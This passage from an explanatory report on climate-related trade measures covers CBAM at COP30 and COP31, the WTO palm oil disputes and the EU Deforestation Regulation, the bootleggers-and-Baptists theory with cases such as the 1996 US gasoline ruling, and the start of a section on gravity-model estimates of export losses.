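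Bolivia's proposal came back at COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025. Oxford Economics, a consultancy, says the issue finally made the agenda there. According to C2ES, however, the conference's Brazilian president only held informal consultations on it, to avoid a dispute over the agenda. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) shows that he grouped trade with three other contested subjects, including rich countries' duty to provide finance.

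Japan warned in Belém against duplicating the WTO's work. Australia feared that trade would distract from the just transition programme. Britain, which plans its own carbon charge from 2027, said that its policy was "not arbitrary" and "not a disguised restriction on trade", Down To Earth reports. That wording suggests that Article 3.5 carries some weight, although Britain would have had to make the same case at the WTO.

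Governments adopted something close to one of the presidency's options, an annual dialogue to put Article 3.5 into practice. The decision, called the Global Mutirão after a Brazilian word for communal work, repeats Article 3.5 and sets up three dialogues at the Bonn talks in 2026, 2027 and 2028. Climate Group's *Moving beyond arguing about CBAM* calls the passage an impressive display of tightrope walking. The dialogues gave India and China the first formal space in the climate talks devoted to trade, but they have no power to change the EU's CBAM.

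The first dialogue took place on 13 June 2026. Down To Earth's *Bonn climate conference 2026* (2026) says that developing countries pressed their concerns about market access and development, while the EU and other rich countries argued that trade rules and sustainability requirements can help clean technologies grow. Saudi Arabia asked the WTO's representatives to explain the difference between "trade-related climate measures" and "climate-related trade measures", among other phrases. They replied that a measure's design, scope and effects matter more than its name, Third World Network reports. Panels have looked for disguised restrictions in the same way. The parties left the scope and expected results of the dialogues for further consultation.

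Brazil had meanwhile started a separate, voluntary Integrated Forum on Climate Change and Trade. According to SDG Action's *Trade at a turning point*, the accompanying Call of Belém asks countries to avoid unilateral trade measures based solely on environmental goals and to look for joint solutions in the forum. Australia, which was cautious about the subject in Belém, later joined Brazil in launching the forum, and C2ES expected a first meeting in Bonn in June. Brazil has reason to prefer the forum to confrontation. It has complained about CBAM alongside India and China, but it has also passed a law creating its own carbon market, and its exporters may be able to compete on clean production.

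### Antalya

A week after COP31 opened in Antalya, Türkiye, on 9 November 2026, the presidency published a draft of the conference's main political decision. It contained nearly everything CBAM's critics had asked for. Carbon Brief's *First draft cover decision lands at COP31* (2026) reports that the text expressed "serious concern" over the spread of unilateral measures and called on developed countries to phase out by the end of 2027 those that harm other countries. The presidency had compiled the parties' proposals without choosing between them, and a note with the draft said it did not reflect consensus.

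Down To Earth's *COP31* reports that some groups wanted the text to name carbon border charges, while Britain wanted to leave the matter to the Bonn dialogues. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, whose members had pushed hardest on trade, still rejected the draft, as did the Arab Group and Russia. They objected to other parts of it, such as new work programmes and a global target for electrification. Ending CBAM evidently mattered less to them than avoiding those provisions.

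Three days later the trade language had shrunk. Carbon Brief's *Second draft ‘cover decision’ at COP31* (2026) compares the two versions:

| Subject | Draft of 16 November | Draft of 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral trade measures | "Expresses serious concern" | "Notes the concerns" |
| Developed countries | Phase out harmful measures by the end of 2027 | No such call |
| Trade dialogues | Develop common guiding principles | Countries invited to share information at their discretion |

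Carbon Brief had expected the weakening. The EU could block any decision by withholding consent, and it had no reason to promise to repeal a law it was extending.

The COP31 talks ended on 22 November, two days late, without a general decision, mainly because of disagreement over fossil fuels. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) lists the EU, Panama and the Marshall Islands among those that objected to a final text that did not mention moving away from fossil fuels. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) attributes the failure to a small group that had blocked such language. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, published by Third World Network, blame the EU and say that groups containing more than a hundred developing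 countries opposed its demand for a fossil-fuel roadmap.

The accounts disagree about who was at fault, but none says that trade prevented an agreement. Chatterjee and Kung, who are sympathetic to CBAM's critics, write that many developing countries would have accepted the final text despite its weakness on unilateral measures. Infobae reports that China had also been ready to support it. The existing dialogues are unaffected because the Belém decision set them up, and the next is due in Bonn in 2027. The parties also failed to agree on the forum that discusses the side effects of climate policies, another place where developing countries had raised trade.

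### Complaints and bargains outside the climate talks

Russia brought the first formal WTO case against CBAM, requesting consultations in May 2025 (DS639). It challenged both the charge and the free allowances in the EU's emissions trading system. Russia is poorly placed to represent developing countries, since EU sanctions already keep out much of its steel. A ruling in its favour might also have little effect. Russia has not joined the interim arrangement for arbitrating appeals, so the EU could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body, as it did in 2020 in an anti-dumping case brought by Russia.

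India has tried bargaining instead. It asked for relief from CBAM during talks on the trade agreement it concluded with the EU in January 2026, but it did not get an exemption, as the Financial Express column notes. India's government says it obtained technical cooperation on recognising Indian carbon prices and verifiers, some financial support for cutting emissions, and a promise that any flexibility the EU grants another country will extend to India. The EU had already promised the United States in August 2025, under threat of tariffs, to work on additional flexibility for small American businesses.

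The promise helps only if the EU gives another country better terms. Moreschi and Medinilla report that the revision now under negotiation would explicitly limit exemptions through trade agreements. They take this as confirmation that other countries have no room to negotiate.

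## How did Indonesia and Malaysia fare against Europe's palm oil and deforestation rules?

Indonesia and Malaysia, which grow more than four-fifths of the world's palm oil, each challenged an EU climate rule at the WTO. Under that rule, palm oil stops counting towards the EU's renewable energy targets by 2030. Each country won a ruling, but neither ruling ended the phase-out. Both governments have also spent years opposing the EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR), which bars listed commodities grown on recently deforested land.

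### How palm oil became the high-risk crop

EU countries must draw a rising share of their transport energy from renewable sources, and fuel suppliers meet much of that requirement by blending in biodiesel made from vegetable oil. Drivers have little reason to prefer biodiesel, so an oil that stops counting towards the requirement loses most of its fuel market, even though it is still legal to sell.

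Biodiesel can cause deforestation through indirect land-use change. For example, if a German farmer sells rapeseed oil to a biodiesel plant rather than a margarine factory, the factory may buy palm oil instead, and a grower in Borneo may clear forest to supply it. The clearing can release more carbon than the biodiesel saves, as the European Commission (2024) argued in defending its rules.

The Renewable Energy Directive of 2018 limited fuels from food and feed crops to a combined 7 per cent of transport energy. It also capped fuels from crops with a high risk of indirect land-use change at each country's 2019 consumption, and required their contribution to fall from the end of 2023 to zero by 2030.

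The directive named no crop. In 2019 the Commission adopted a delegated act, a technical regulation made under powers in the directive, which sets two thresholds. A crop is high risk if its planted area worldwide has grown since 2008 by more than 1 per cent and 100,000 hectares a year, and if it scores above 10 per cent on this formula:

score = (share of growth on forest + 2.6 × share of growth on peat) ÷ productivity factor

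Peat gets extra weight because drained peat releases carbon for decades. The productivity factor lowers the score of crops that yield more energy per hectare.

| | Oil palm | Soybean |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly growth in area | 702,500 hectares (4.0%) | 3,183,500 hectares (3.0%) |
| Share of growth on forest | 45% | 8% |
| Share of growth on peat | 23% | none |
| Productivity factor | 2.5 | 1 |
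| Score | 42% | 8% |
| Growth multiplied by score | about 295,000 hectares | about 255,000 hectares |

Only palm oil crossed both thresholds. But the formula measures where a crop spreads, not how much land clearing a fuel causes. In the example above, it would attribute the clearing in Borneo to palm oil, although the German farmer's rapeseed diesel caused it.

### What the panels accepted and what they faulted

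Indonesia brought its case (DS593) in December 2019 and Malaysia (DS600) in January 2021. Malaysia's report came out first, in March 2024, because Indonesia asked to suspend its own case. WTO's *European Union and Certain Member States* (2024) gives the panel's answer to each of Malaysia's claims:

| Malaysia's claim | Panel's finding |
|---|---|
| The phase-out has no legitimate aim, or restricts trade more than necessary | Rejected, with one dissent |
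| It discriminates against palm oil under the agreement on technical barriers | Upheld, because of late data review and faulty low-risk criteria |
| It treats palm fuel worse than European fuels and other imports (GATT Articles III and I) | Upheld |
| It is a ban or quota on imports (Article XI) | Rejected |
| Certification of low-risk palm fuel is an unnecessary obstacle to trade | Upheld |
| The EU did not notify its draft rules or invite comments | Upheld |
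| The EU ignored international standards | Rejected |
| The EU ignored developing countries' special needs | Rejected |

Malaysia also argued that the climate aim was a cover for protecting European producers. Unlike the judges in the tuna and shrimp cases, this panel ruled on that charge, and two of its three members rejected it. They held that limiting emissions from land-use change is a legitimate aim even when the land lies outside the EU. They also accepted that the phase-out relates to conserving natural resources, under paragraph (g) of Article XX, and is necessary to protect life and health, under paragraph (b). The panel accepted none of the six milder alternatives Malaysia proposed, including voluntary palm oil certification.

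The EU lost under the chapeau because of how it ran the scheme. It had not promptly reviewed the data it used to decide which crops are high risk. Its certification process was also flawed. Palm growers could in principle have fuel certified as low risk by raising yields or planting abandoned land, but the WTO panel found that the criteria and procedure lacked the elements needed for certification. A rule with current data and a working certification process could therefore be lawful and still remove most palm fuel from the market.

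The panel was harder on France. France reduced a tax on fuel distributors when they blended in approved biofuels, but it had removed palm oil from the approved list while keeping rapeseed and soy. The panel found that this taxed palm fuel more heavily than competing domestic fuels and did so "so as to afford protection to domestic production". That test is based on how a tax is designed and applied, so the finding does not prove a protectionist motive. The panel accepted the tax's environmental purpose under Article XX and faulted only its administration, under the article's opening clause (the chapeau). It rejected Malaysia's claim that the tax was a harmful subsidy and, for lack of evidence, its complaint against Lithuania.

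The WTO's ruling on Indonesia's complaint, *European Union* (2025), came on 10 January 2025 and was much the same as Malaysia's. The Jakarta Post's *RI victory in CPO case at WTO may mean little in practice* (2025) reports that the panel found Indonesian palm fuel was treated less favourably than European rapeseed and sunflower fuels and imported soy. The panel also faulted the data review, the low-risk certification and the French tax, according to the Malaysian Palm Oil Board's *Palm News* (2026). The EU could have blocked both reports by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body, but it let WTO members adopt them.

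### The dissenting panelist

One panelist in Malaysia's case thought the phase-out's objective included "an element of protectionism". In April 2017 the European Parliament had called for an end to palm oil in fuel and for promoting oils from "domestically cultivated rape and sunflower seeds". The EU had also long taken anti-dumping action against imported biodiesel. Delzeit and colleagues calculated in a Kiel working paper that the restriction would benefit European farmers, who would grow more rapeseed and sell it at higher prices.

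This is better evidence than Mexico had in the tuna case, where it quoted one congressman. It shows that the Parliament wanted to help European growers. It is weaker evidence about the final law, because the Parliament does not legislate alone, and the law replaced a phase-out naming palm oil with a test that any crop could fail. The panelist also cited an internal Commission opinion from 2018 on the Parliament's earlier draft. The opinion found no sound science to justify singling out palm oil, but added that palm oil causes more emissions on average than other oil crops.

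The panelist also argued that soy carries a similar risk. Of nine studies that compared the two crops, seven estimated higher emissions for soy diesel than for palm diesel. Professor Finkbeiner, an expert witness for Malaysia, argued that the climate responds to the total area cleared, and on that measure the two crops are close, as the last row of the first table shows. But policymakers setting fuel rules need to know the effect of producing one more tonne of oil, and soy's total is large partly because so much of it is grown to feed animals.

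The argument about yields is harder to answer. The EU gave soy the same productivity factor as rapeseed, although figures that Delzeit and colleagues collected put soy's fuel yield per hectare at roughly a third of rapeseed's. With a factor of 0.35, soy would score 23 per cent, more than twice the threshold. The EU can reply that soy oil is only about a fifth of the seed and that growers plant mainly for the protein meal, so only part of each hectare should be attributed to the fuel. Either accounting is defensible, but the EU chose the one that spared soy, which its own farmers also grow.

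### Both sides claim victory

Malaysia's commodities minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the ruling "vindicates Malaysia's pursuit of justice", according to Eco-Business' *In landmark deforestation case WTO finds EU discriminated against palm oil*. Indonesia's chief economic minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said his country had proved it could "fight and win against discriminatory practices". But AFP's *WTO favours EU over Indonesia on palm oil restrictions* (2025) quoted a Geneva trade official who thought Indonesia's case had gone largely the EU's way. The official was right about the policy's aim. Experts told The Jakarta Post that the practical result would depend on what the EU did next.

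Shangbao Indonesia's *印尼贸易部WTO争端胜诉 成功保住价值7万亿盾对欧出口市场* (2026) reports the Indonesian trade ministry's claim, made in July 2026, that WTO wins against the EU in 2025 had preserved $437 million of exports. That total includes stainless steel and biodiesel, on which Indonesia had fought separate cases over import duties, so it is weak evidence of what the palm oil ruling achieved.

The EU missed its deadlines for complying with the WTO rulings, which were 1 January 2026 in Malaysia's case and 24 February in Indonesia's. EFE's *Indonesia solicita a OMC medidas compensatorias de la UE* reports that in March Indonesia asked to retaliate against $2.8 billion to $5.6 billion of trade a year, and the WTO referred the amount to an arbitrator. In its earlier tuna dispute, Mexico was granted about a third of the amount it requested.

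### The soy veto

The European Commission responded to the rulings with a new delegated act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 10.4.2026* (2026), which would have counted crop expansion from 2014 instead of 2008 and set yearly steps down to zero in 2030. It cut palm oil's productivity factor from 2.5 to 2.2, which on the old expansion figures would raise its score from 42 to 48 per cent. Soy also fell under the act. According to G4Food's *Brazilia cere UE să refacă regulile pentru biocombustibilii din soia*, the new estimate is that 14.1 per cent of soy's expansion between 2014 and 2021 was on carbon-rich land.

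So the Commission had moved towards the dissenting panelist's position by treating the two crops alike. The European Parliament blocked the act on 8 July 2026, by 388 votes to 248. In its resolution, *Objection to a delegated act* (2026), Parliament argued that the WTO had asked for timely data, not a new starting year, and that soy would probably pass if the data ran from 2008 onwards. This is a fair point, since the Commission said it wanted to smooth out yearly fluctuations, which does not explain why it dropped the earlier years.

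The rest of the resolution better supports the charge of green protectionism. It estimates that the soy classification would cost European farmers €36 million, crushers €120 million and the biodiesel industry up to €1.3 billion. It asks the Commission to recognise soy grown in the EU, or in countries with equivalent and verified standards, as low risk, on the grounds that European soy does not drive deforestation. It does not request the same treatment for palm oil from places where plantations replaced no forest. It calls palm oil's classification "scientifically robust and uncontested", although Indonesia and Malaysia had contested it for years. European farm and biodiesel groups welcomed the vote.

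So did soy exporters, whose interests here conflict with those of Indonesia and Malaysia. Brazil's environment minister, João Paulo Capobianco, said that Brazilian data put the share well below 10 per cent. Argentina also contested the Commission's method, and La Capital's *El aceite de soja no será considerado de alto riesgo ILUC* reports that the province of Santa Fe had feared for biodiesel exports worth $390 million a year. Treating soy and palm oil equally would have answered Malaysia's complaint, but Argentina would have lost a market.

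The veto left palm oil as the only high-risk crop. It also blocked the new data, along with the changes to low-risk certification that the Parliament itself had wanted to keep. *Why soy biofuels must be considered a high deforestation risk* (2026), by the European environmental campaign group T&E, says that France, Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands are already phasing out soy fuel on their own. That removes their preference for soy over palm oil but not their preference for rapeseed.

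### What the deforestation law requires

Malaysia proposed several alternatives to the panel, including the approach of the EU's own deforestation initiative. In principle, that approach suits careful producers better because it judges the plot where a crop grew rather than the crop's worldwide record. Yet the resulting law, the EUDR of 2023, drew wider opposition than the biofuel rule.

The EUDR covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, and many products made from them. Goods may not enter the EU market, or leave it as exports, if they come from land cleared of forest after 31 December 2020. They must also comply with the laws of the country that produced them. The first company to place a product on the market has to:

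1. collect the coordinates of every plot the product came from, with a mapped boundary for plots over four hectares, except for cattle;
2. assess the risk that any plot breaks the rules, and reduce that risk where it is more than negligible;
3. file a due diligence statement in an EU database and give customs its reference number.

The Commission rates countries by risk. HotNews.ro's *30 decembrie 2026* lists Russia, Belarus, Myanmar and North Korea as high risk and Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia as standard risk. About 140 countries are low risk, including all EU members, the United States and China. Companies buying from low-risk countries can skip the second step, and inspectors check a smaller share of them.

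Indonesia and Malaysia objected mainly to the cut-off date and the ratings. A farmer who cleared land in 2021 with a valid permit cannot sell produce from that land to Europe, so the EU's date overrides national law. This complaint about imposition has some force, although Europe has a stake in the forests because of their carbon, whereas Norland had no stake in Suran's river. The complaint about disguised protectionism is weaker, because the law also binds European foresters and cattle farmers, and Europe grows no palm oil, cocoa or coffee worth protecting.

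After Indonesian and Malaysian ministers travelled to Brussels together in May 2023, the two governments and the Commission set up a joint task force. It first met that August and worked on smallholders, national certification schemes, traceability and the data behind the risk ratings. The task force let the two countries raise concerns regularly, but the Commission kept the power to decide, and neither country obtained a low-risk rating.

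### Two postponements and a shorter list

Companies were to start complying with the deforestation law on 30 December 2024, but the EU postponed the date by a year in December 2024 and by another year in December 2025. Abnett (2026), in *EU adds some palm oil products to deforestation law, removes leather*, attributes the delay to opposition from Brazil, Indonesia and the United States, which said compliance would be costly and hurt their exports. Several EU governments and European forestry groups had also pressed for relief, and the Commission blamed its own database for the second delay. Producing countries therefore had allies inside the EU that they had lacked when opposing the biofuel rule.

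The simplifications have helped European producers more than Indonesian ones. Under the 2025 changes, companies further down the supply chain no longer file their own statements. Small growers who sell their own produce can file a single short declaration, but only if they are in a low-risk country, so a Finnish forest owner can use it but an Indonesian palm farmer cannot. *EUDR 2026*, by the certification company SCS Global Services, says that compliance costs are down 75 per cent. Most of these savings go to businesses inside the EU.

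In September 2026 the EU also changed the product list, removing leather and hides and adding soluble coffee, frozen beef tongue and a range of palm oil derivatives. The additions take effect in December 2027. Miljö & Utveckling's *EU ändrar i EUDR* reports that the Commission removed leather because hides are worth little next to meat and European firms struggle to get the necessary information from suppliers. The Commission admitted that the removal could open gaps. Palm oil buyers face similar trouble with suppliers, yet the EU added to the list of palm oil products covered. Covering derivatives closes a loophole, since a factory could otherwise turn untraced palm oil into fatty acids abroad and ship them freely into the EU. It also protects European processors, who must use traced oil, from that competition.

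By early December 2026 a third delay looked unlikely. According to *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026), by the Irish law firm Matheson, the law applies from 30 December 2026, and from 30 June 2027 for micro and small businesses set up before the end of 2024. Ireland's draft penalties include fines of up to €10 million or 4 per cent of EU turnover.

### Small farmers and falling forest loss

Smallholders farm about two-fifths of Indonesia's oil palm area and more than a quarter of Malaysia's. To illustrate how the burden differs by farm size, suppose that surveying a two-hectare farm and collecting its documents costs $60. At three tonnes of oil per hectare, that is $10 a tonne in the first year. A 2,000-hectare estate that spent $3,000 would pay 50 cents a tonne. Even $10 is about 1 per cent of a typical palm oil price, so the survey alone should not drive smallholders out of the market.

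The larger danger for smallholders is that mills may stop buying from them. Palm fruit spoils within a day or two, so a mill buys from many nearby farms and presses their fruit together. One plot without coordinates, or without the land title that many smallholders lack, can make the whole batch unsellable in Europe. A mill that sells there may find it cheaper to drop small farms than to help them document their land. The cost to smallholders therefore depends heavily on whether mills, governments or European buyers pay for the paperwork.

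Forest loss has fallen in both countries. According to satellite estimates, Indonesia lost more than 900,000 hectares of primary forest in 2016 and less than 300,000 in each year from 2020 to 2024. Malaysia's annual loss fell by more than half over the same period. Most of the decline came before the EU adopted the EUDR. It also came after most of the years used to calculate palm oil's score of 42 per cent, so the panels' criticism of the EU's old data was substantive as well as procedural.

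Forest loss fell for several reasons. Indonesia stopped issuing permits in primary forest and peatland, froze new palm oil permits from 2018 to 2021 and rewetted drained peat after the fires of 2015. Malaysia capped its palm oil area in 2019. Large traders promised their customers, many of them European, not to buy from newly cleared land. Palm oil was also cheap for much of the 2010s, which gave growers less reason to plant, and wet years limited fires. Even after prices reached a record in 2022, Indonesia's forest loss rose in 2023 but stayed at about a third of its 2016 level, which suggests that policy and pressure from buyers helped reduce it.

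The EUDR could help preserve that gain, but Europe buys only around a tenth of Indonesia's palm oil exports, and a company can send documented oil to Rotterdam and the rest to India or China. The law also does not cover rice or sugar cane, for which Indonesia's government is now clearing land in Papua.

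## Who stands behind environmental trade barriers at home?

European farmers and environmental campaigners agreed for years that Europe should stop using palm oil in fuel. They disagreed about soy, and in July 2026 the European Parliament sided with the farmers. The standard account of such alliances comes from Bruce Yandle, an American economist who began reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in 1976. To his surprise, the officials he met knew plenty of economics, and industry representatives feared he might succeed in abolishing costly rules.

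### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, also want the laws because their legal competitors must close for the day. Politicians can satisfy both groups while talking only about morals.

The theory predicts which rules pass, what form they take and who resists their repeal. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), argues that neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone, so lasting rules need both groups. The bootleggers care about a rule's details, since they want the bars shut on Sundays but would never support a ban on Sunday drinking. In environmental law, Yandle expects industry to favour compulsory technologies and stricter limits for new plants than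 for old ones, and to oppose emissions taxes. His main example is the American Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. This helped eastern producers of high-sulphur coal by removing their western competitors' advantage.

Once such a rule exists, the firms that profit from it defend it, and the campaigners monitor its enforcement at no cost to those firms. Yandle expects reform mainly when changes in technology or prices make the rule a burden to the protected firms.

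The theory's weakness is that it fits too easily, because almost any rule benefits somebody. Yandle himself writes that once people know the theory, they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere, and *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another former government economist, calls the phenomenon universal. But the fact that someone benefits from a rule does not prove that they plotted to get it. In the early 1990s, for example, protection of the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of American federal forest to loggers but only 320,000 acres belonging to the timber company Weyerhaeuser. Lumber prices soared, and the company's profit for one quarter rose 81 per cent. That gain does not show that Weyerhaeuser obtained the restrictions, or that they failed to protect the owls.

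### When American rules went abroad

Elizabeth DeSombre, an American political scientist, applied the idea to trade. *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment* (DeSombre, 1995) studied the origins of thirteen American laws that use import restrictions to make other countries adopt conservation measures. She concluded that the laws were "not simply industry efforts to gain protection". Typically, environmentalists had first won a costly domestic rule over an industry's opposition. The industry then wanted its foreign competitors to bear the same cost or leave the American market, and the environmentalists wanted the rule to protect more animals, so the two lobbied together for import restrictions.

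The turtle rules followed this sequence. American shrimpers fought the requirement to use turtle excluder devices and blockaded Texas ports in 1989. That year Congress extended the requirement to foreign fleets, and the sponsors included Louisiana's senators, who represented many of those shrimpers. A Georgia fishermen's association later joined Earth Island Institute in suing the State Department to apply the law more widely. The shrimpers therefore acted as bootleggers in supporting the rule for foreign fleets, though they had opposed it for themselves.

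Thirteen laws that passed cannot show how many proposals failed because they lacked an industry ally. In a later book, DeSombre examines the wider question of why the United States pushes some of its domestic rules on other countries, using cases from endangered species, air pollution and fisheries.

Firms in this position have a fair claim to equal treatment if the rule really reduces their sales. DeSombre's *Environmental Harm as Economic Subsidy* reviews studies in which economists disagreed about whether environmental rules have this effect. Joseph Kalt found in 1988 that American industries with higher compliance costs exported less successfully, while James Tobey found in 1990 that the strictness of countries' environmental rules was unrelated to their net exports. DeSombre points out that most of the studies that found little or no effect look at whole economies, whereas the regulated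 industry bears the cost.

DeSombre proposes replacing bans with a duty equal to the cost that foreign producers avoid. Suppose turtle devices and lost catch add 30 cents to the cost of a kilogram of American shrimp. A 30-cent duty would put an Indian trawler without the devices on equal terms, and its owner could choose between paying and complying. A ban would lose him the whole American price, which averaged $9.87 for Indian wild shrimp in 2018–19. Equal treatment can justify the 30 cents, but anything beyond that needs an environmental justification. She concedes that governments would still judge one another's standards, and that exporters who resent bans as bullying would resent the duties too.

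Austria's 1992 timber law fails even the simpler test of equal treatment. It raised the tariff on all tropical timber, regardless of how it was harvested, but not on timber from temperate forests like Austria's own.

### Whose gasoline counted in 1990?

In January 1995 Venezuela brought the complaint that led to the Appellate Body's first ruling, and Brazil joined it. The American Clean Air Act, as amended in 1990, required that ordinary gasoline be no dirtier than it was that year. Smoggy cities had to use a cleaner, reformulated gasoline, which was compared with 1990 gasoline on only a few properties, including sulphur.

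The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then had to decide whose 1990 gasoline to use for the comparison. It held each established American refinery to that refinery's own 1990 quality, and let those with incomplete records reconstruct the figure from other data. Importers could use their own figure only if they had full test records, and EPA's *Regulation of Fuels and Fuel Additives* (1997) reports that just one did. The rest had to meet the "statutory baseline", roughly the average quality of American gasoline in 1990. Some invented sulphur levels, in parts per million, show the effect:

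| Refinery | Sulphur in 1990 | Limit from 1995 | May it sell gasoline at 450? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 500 | 500 | Yes |
| Louisiana | 100 | 100 | No |
| Venezuela | 450 | 300, applied to the importer's yearly average | Only if the importer offsets it |

To sell a tanker of the Venezuelan gasoline, the importer must find a tanker of the same size at 150, so it will pay the Venezuelan refinery less. Brazil told the panel that its finished gasoline now sold as a cheaper blending ingredient.

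The United States answered that the treatment was equal overall. If the Texas and Louisiana refineries sell the same amount, their limits average 300, which is also the importer's limit. Brazil replied that imports still had to be cleaner than about half of American gasoline. The panel agreed with the complainants that identical gasoline must be treated the same, whoever refined it.

The evidence of a protectionist motive was mixed, according to the WTO panel's report on the case. Venezuela said an American official had publicly endorsed the discrimination as a way to protect domestic gasoline, but the United States said the statement expressed concern for the environment. One clause offered better terms to importers that were also foreign refiners and had sent at least 75 per cent of a refinery's 1990 output to the United States. Venezuela said only Canadian refineries were likely to qualify,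 but none did. Imports held up, and Venezuela's share of them rose from 11.5 to 18.5 per cent between early 1994 and early 1995.

The failed attempt to change the rule fits Yandle's theory better. In May 1994 the EPA proposed letting foreign refiners establish their own baselines for reformulated gasoline. Public comment was largely negative, and in September Congress denied the EPA funding to carry out the proposal.

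But the EPA also had an environmental reason for caution. If foreign refiners could choose their baseline, the dirty ones would choose their own 1990 level and the clean ones would choose the average. Suppose two foreign refineries made gasoline at 450 and 150 in 1990, an average of 300. They would receive limits of 450 and 300, so their average could lawfully rise to 375.

In April 1996 the Appellate Body accepted that the rule related to conserving clean air, which the panel had classed as an exhaustible natural resource. The United States lost under the chapeau because it had not seriously explored cooperation with Venezuela and Brazil on checking refinery data, and because it had considered the cost of the average standard for its own refiners but not for foreign ones. The judges held that the discrimination "must have been foreseen", and called it both unjustifiable and a disguised restriction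 on trade. Mexico and the shrimp complainants never obtained a finding of disguised restriction. The finding against the United States does not prove that refiners wrote the rule, because the judges read "disguised restriction" to include unjustifiable discrimination under cover of a permitted aim.

The EPA's 1997 remedy shows that the discrimination was unnecessary. Foreign refiners of conventional gasoline could apply for their own baseline, subject to tracking and inspection. To address self-selection, the agency would monitor the quality of the remaining imports and tighten their limit if imported gasoline as a whole became too dirty.

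### Rapeseed growers and the palm oil phase-out

In June 2018 French farmers blockaded refineries and fuel depots because the oil company Total planned to process up to 300,000 tonnes of palm oil a year at La Mède, near Marseille. They wanted the fuel made from French rapeseed. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth opposed the plant out of concern for tropical forests. That December the National Assembly, against the government's advice, removed palm oil's tax advantage as a biofuel. In November 2019 deputies voted to postpone the change until 2026, then reversed themselves the next day after an outcry. A WTO panel later found that this tax protected domestic production. Its history matches Yandle's predictions about passage and repeal.

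The industry's trade complaints show its commercial interest more openly. At the request of the European Biodiesel Board, which represents producers, the EU imposed anti-dumping duties on biodiesel from Argentina and Indonesia in 2013. After WTO panels faulted those duties, the EU imposed anti-subsidy duties on biodiesel from both countries in 2019, again in response to a complaint from producers. These complaints prove that European producers wanted less foreign biodiesel, but not that they designed the palm oil rule.

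European industry was also divided. Total, Eni of Italy and Neste of Finland made fuel from palm oil, so the phase-out hurt some large European companies while helping rapeseed growers.

The 2026 vote on soy is more revealing because it separated the farmers from their green allies. Although soy also competes with rapeseed, which gave farmers a reason to welcome its exclusion, some of them grow it, and European crushers and biodiesel plants process it. As the theory predicts, the campaigners had farmers' support when they won the restriction on palm oil but not when they lost the one on soy, although the Parliament's objection to the Commission's data had some merit.

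### Steel, cement and fertiliser

Europe's heavy industries followed the sequence that DeSombre found in the United States. They resisted the cost of emissions trading and obtained free allowances. When the EU began to plan a border charge, the steel, cement and fertiliser associations supported it but wanted to keep their free allowances as well. The aluminium producers doubted it would help them.

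How far the EU accommodated these demands matters more than that firms made them. The steel mill in the earlier CBAM example emits 2.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, with a benchmark of 1.4 tonnes and a carbon price of €80. If European mills kept all their free allowances and importers paid for every tonne emitted, an importer would owe €176 per tonne of steel and a European mill with the same emissions would owe €64. The €112 difference would be pure protection. The 2023 law avoids this by giving importers a deduction that shrinks as the free allowances do. In 1999, Yandle asked whether anyone could name a firm that had lobbied for more taxes. European steelmakers accepted a carbon price they had long resisted, on condition that their competitors paid it too.

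These industries have also sought protection without an environmental argument. The EU has restricted steel imports with quotas since 2018, and in October 2025 the Commission proposed cutting the tariff-free volume by 47 per cent and doubling the duty on the rest to 50 per cent. Fertiliser makers won anti-dumping duties in 2019 on a liquid nitrogen fertiliser from Russia, the United States, and Trinidad and Tobago. Since stronger protection was available openly, CBAM would be a roundabout way to shelter steel. But the industries that obtained those measures also gain from any CBAM rule that raises importers' costs, such as the mark-up on default emission values. When farm groups and the French and Italian governments sought to suspend the charge on fertiliser in early 2026, the fertiliser makers objected.

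### Do protectionist motives predict the measures?

Case studies tend to pick famous quarrels, so statistical tests are a useful check. The political scientists Jean-Frédéric Morin, Andreas Dür and Lisa Lechner recorded the environmental clauses in 630 trade agreements signed between 1947 and 2016. In their 2018 article *Mapping the Trade and Environment Nexus*, they found that such clauses were more likely when governments were democratic, faced import competition and cared about the environment. This fits both halves of Yandle's coalition. But trading partners agreed to these clauses, so the result may not carry over to bans that one government imposes alone.

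Gianluca Orefice (2017) studied the complaints that governments raise in WTO committees about one another's health rules and technical standards. He found that exporting countries complained more after the importing country had cut its tariffs, which suggests that governments replace tariffs with other barriers. A more innocent explanation is that exporters may notice an old standard only once the tariff no longer keeps their goods out. Most of these standards also have nothing to do with the environment.

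Josh Ederington and Jenny Minier (2003) used data on American manufacturing to test whether governments use environmental regulation to protect domestic industry. Earlier studies had taken the strictness of regulation as given and found that it hardly affected trade. When Ederington and Minier allowed for the possibility that governments set regulation partly in response to imports, the estimated effect became much larger. They concluded that governments do use environmental policy as a secondary trade barrier. In their data, however, the protection took the form of lighter regulation for American industries facing import competition, which a foreign exporter cannot challenge under Article XX.

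## How much do environmental and product standards cut developing countries' exports?

Exporting governments object to environmental trade rules mainly because they expect to lose sales. Economists estimate these losses in two ways. One is to use trade records to compare strict importers with lax ones, or the years before and after a rule changed. The other is to project a new rule's effects using a model of the world economy.

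Most of the evidence from recorded trade concerns food safety, because dozens of governments set numerical limits on toxins and pesticides, whereas embargoes like those on tuna and shrimp are too rare for statistical analysis. Nearly all estimates of the effects of the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) are projections.

### How the gravity model works

The usual tool for recorded trade is the gravity model, which takes its name from Newton's law. Large economies trade more with each other and distant ones trade less. Economists measure how strongly by fitting an equation to records of who sold how much to whom. For a single food product it looks like this:

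ln(trade) = constant + a × ln(importer's income) + b × ln(exporter's supply) − c × ln(distance) + β × ln(limit) + other terms

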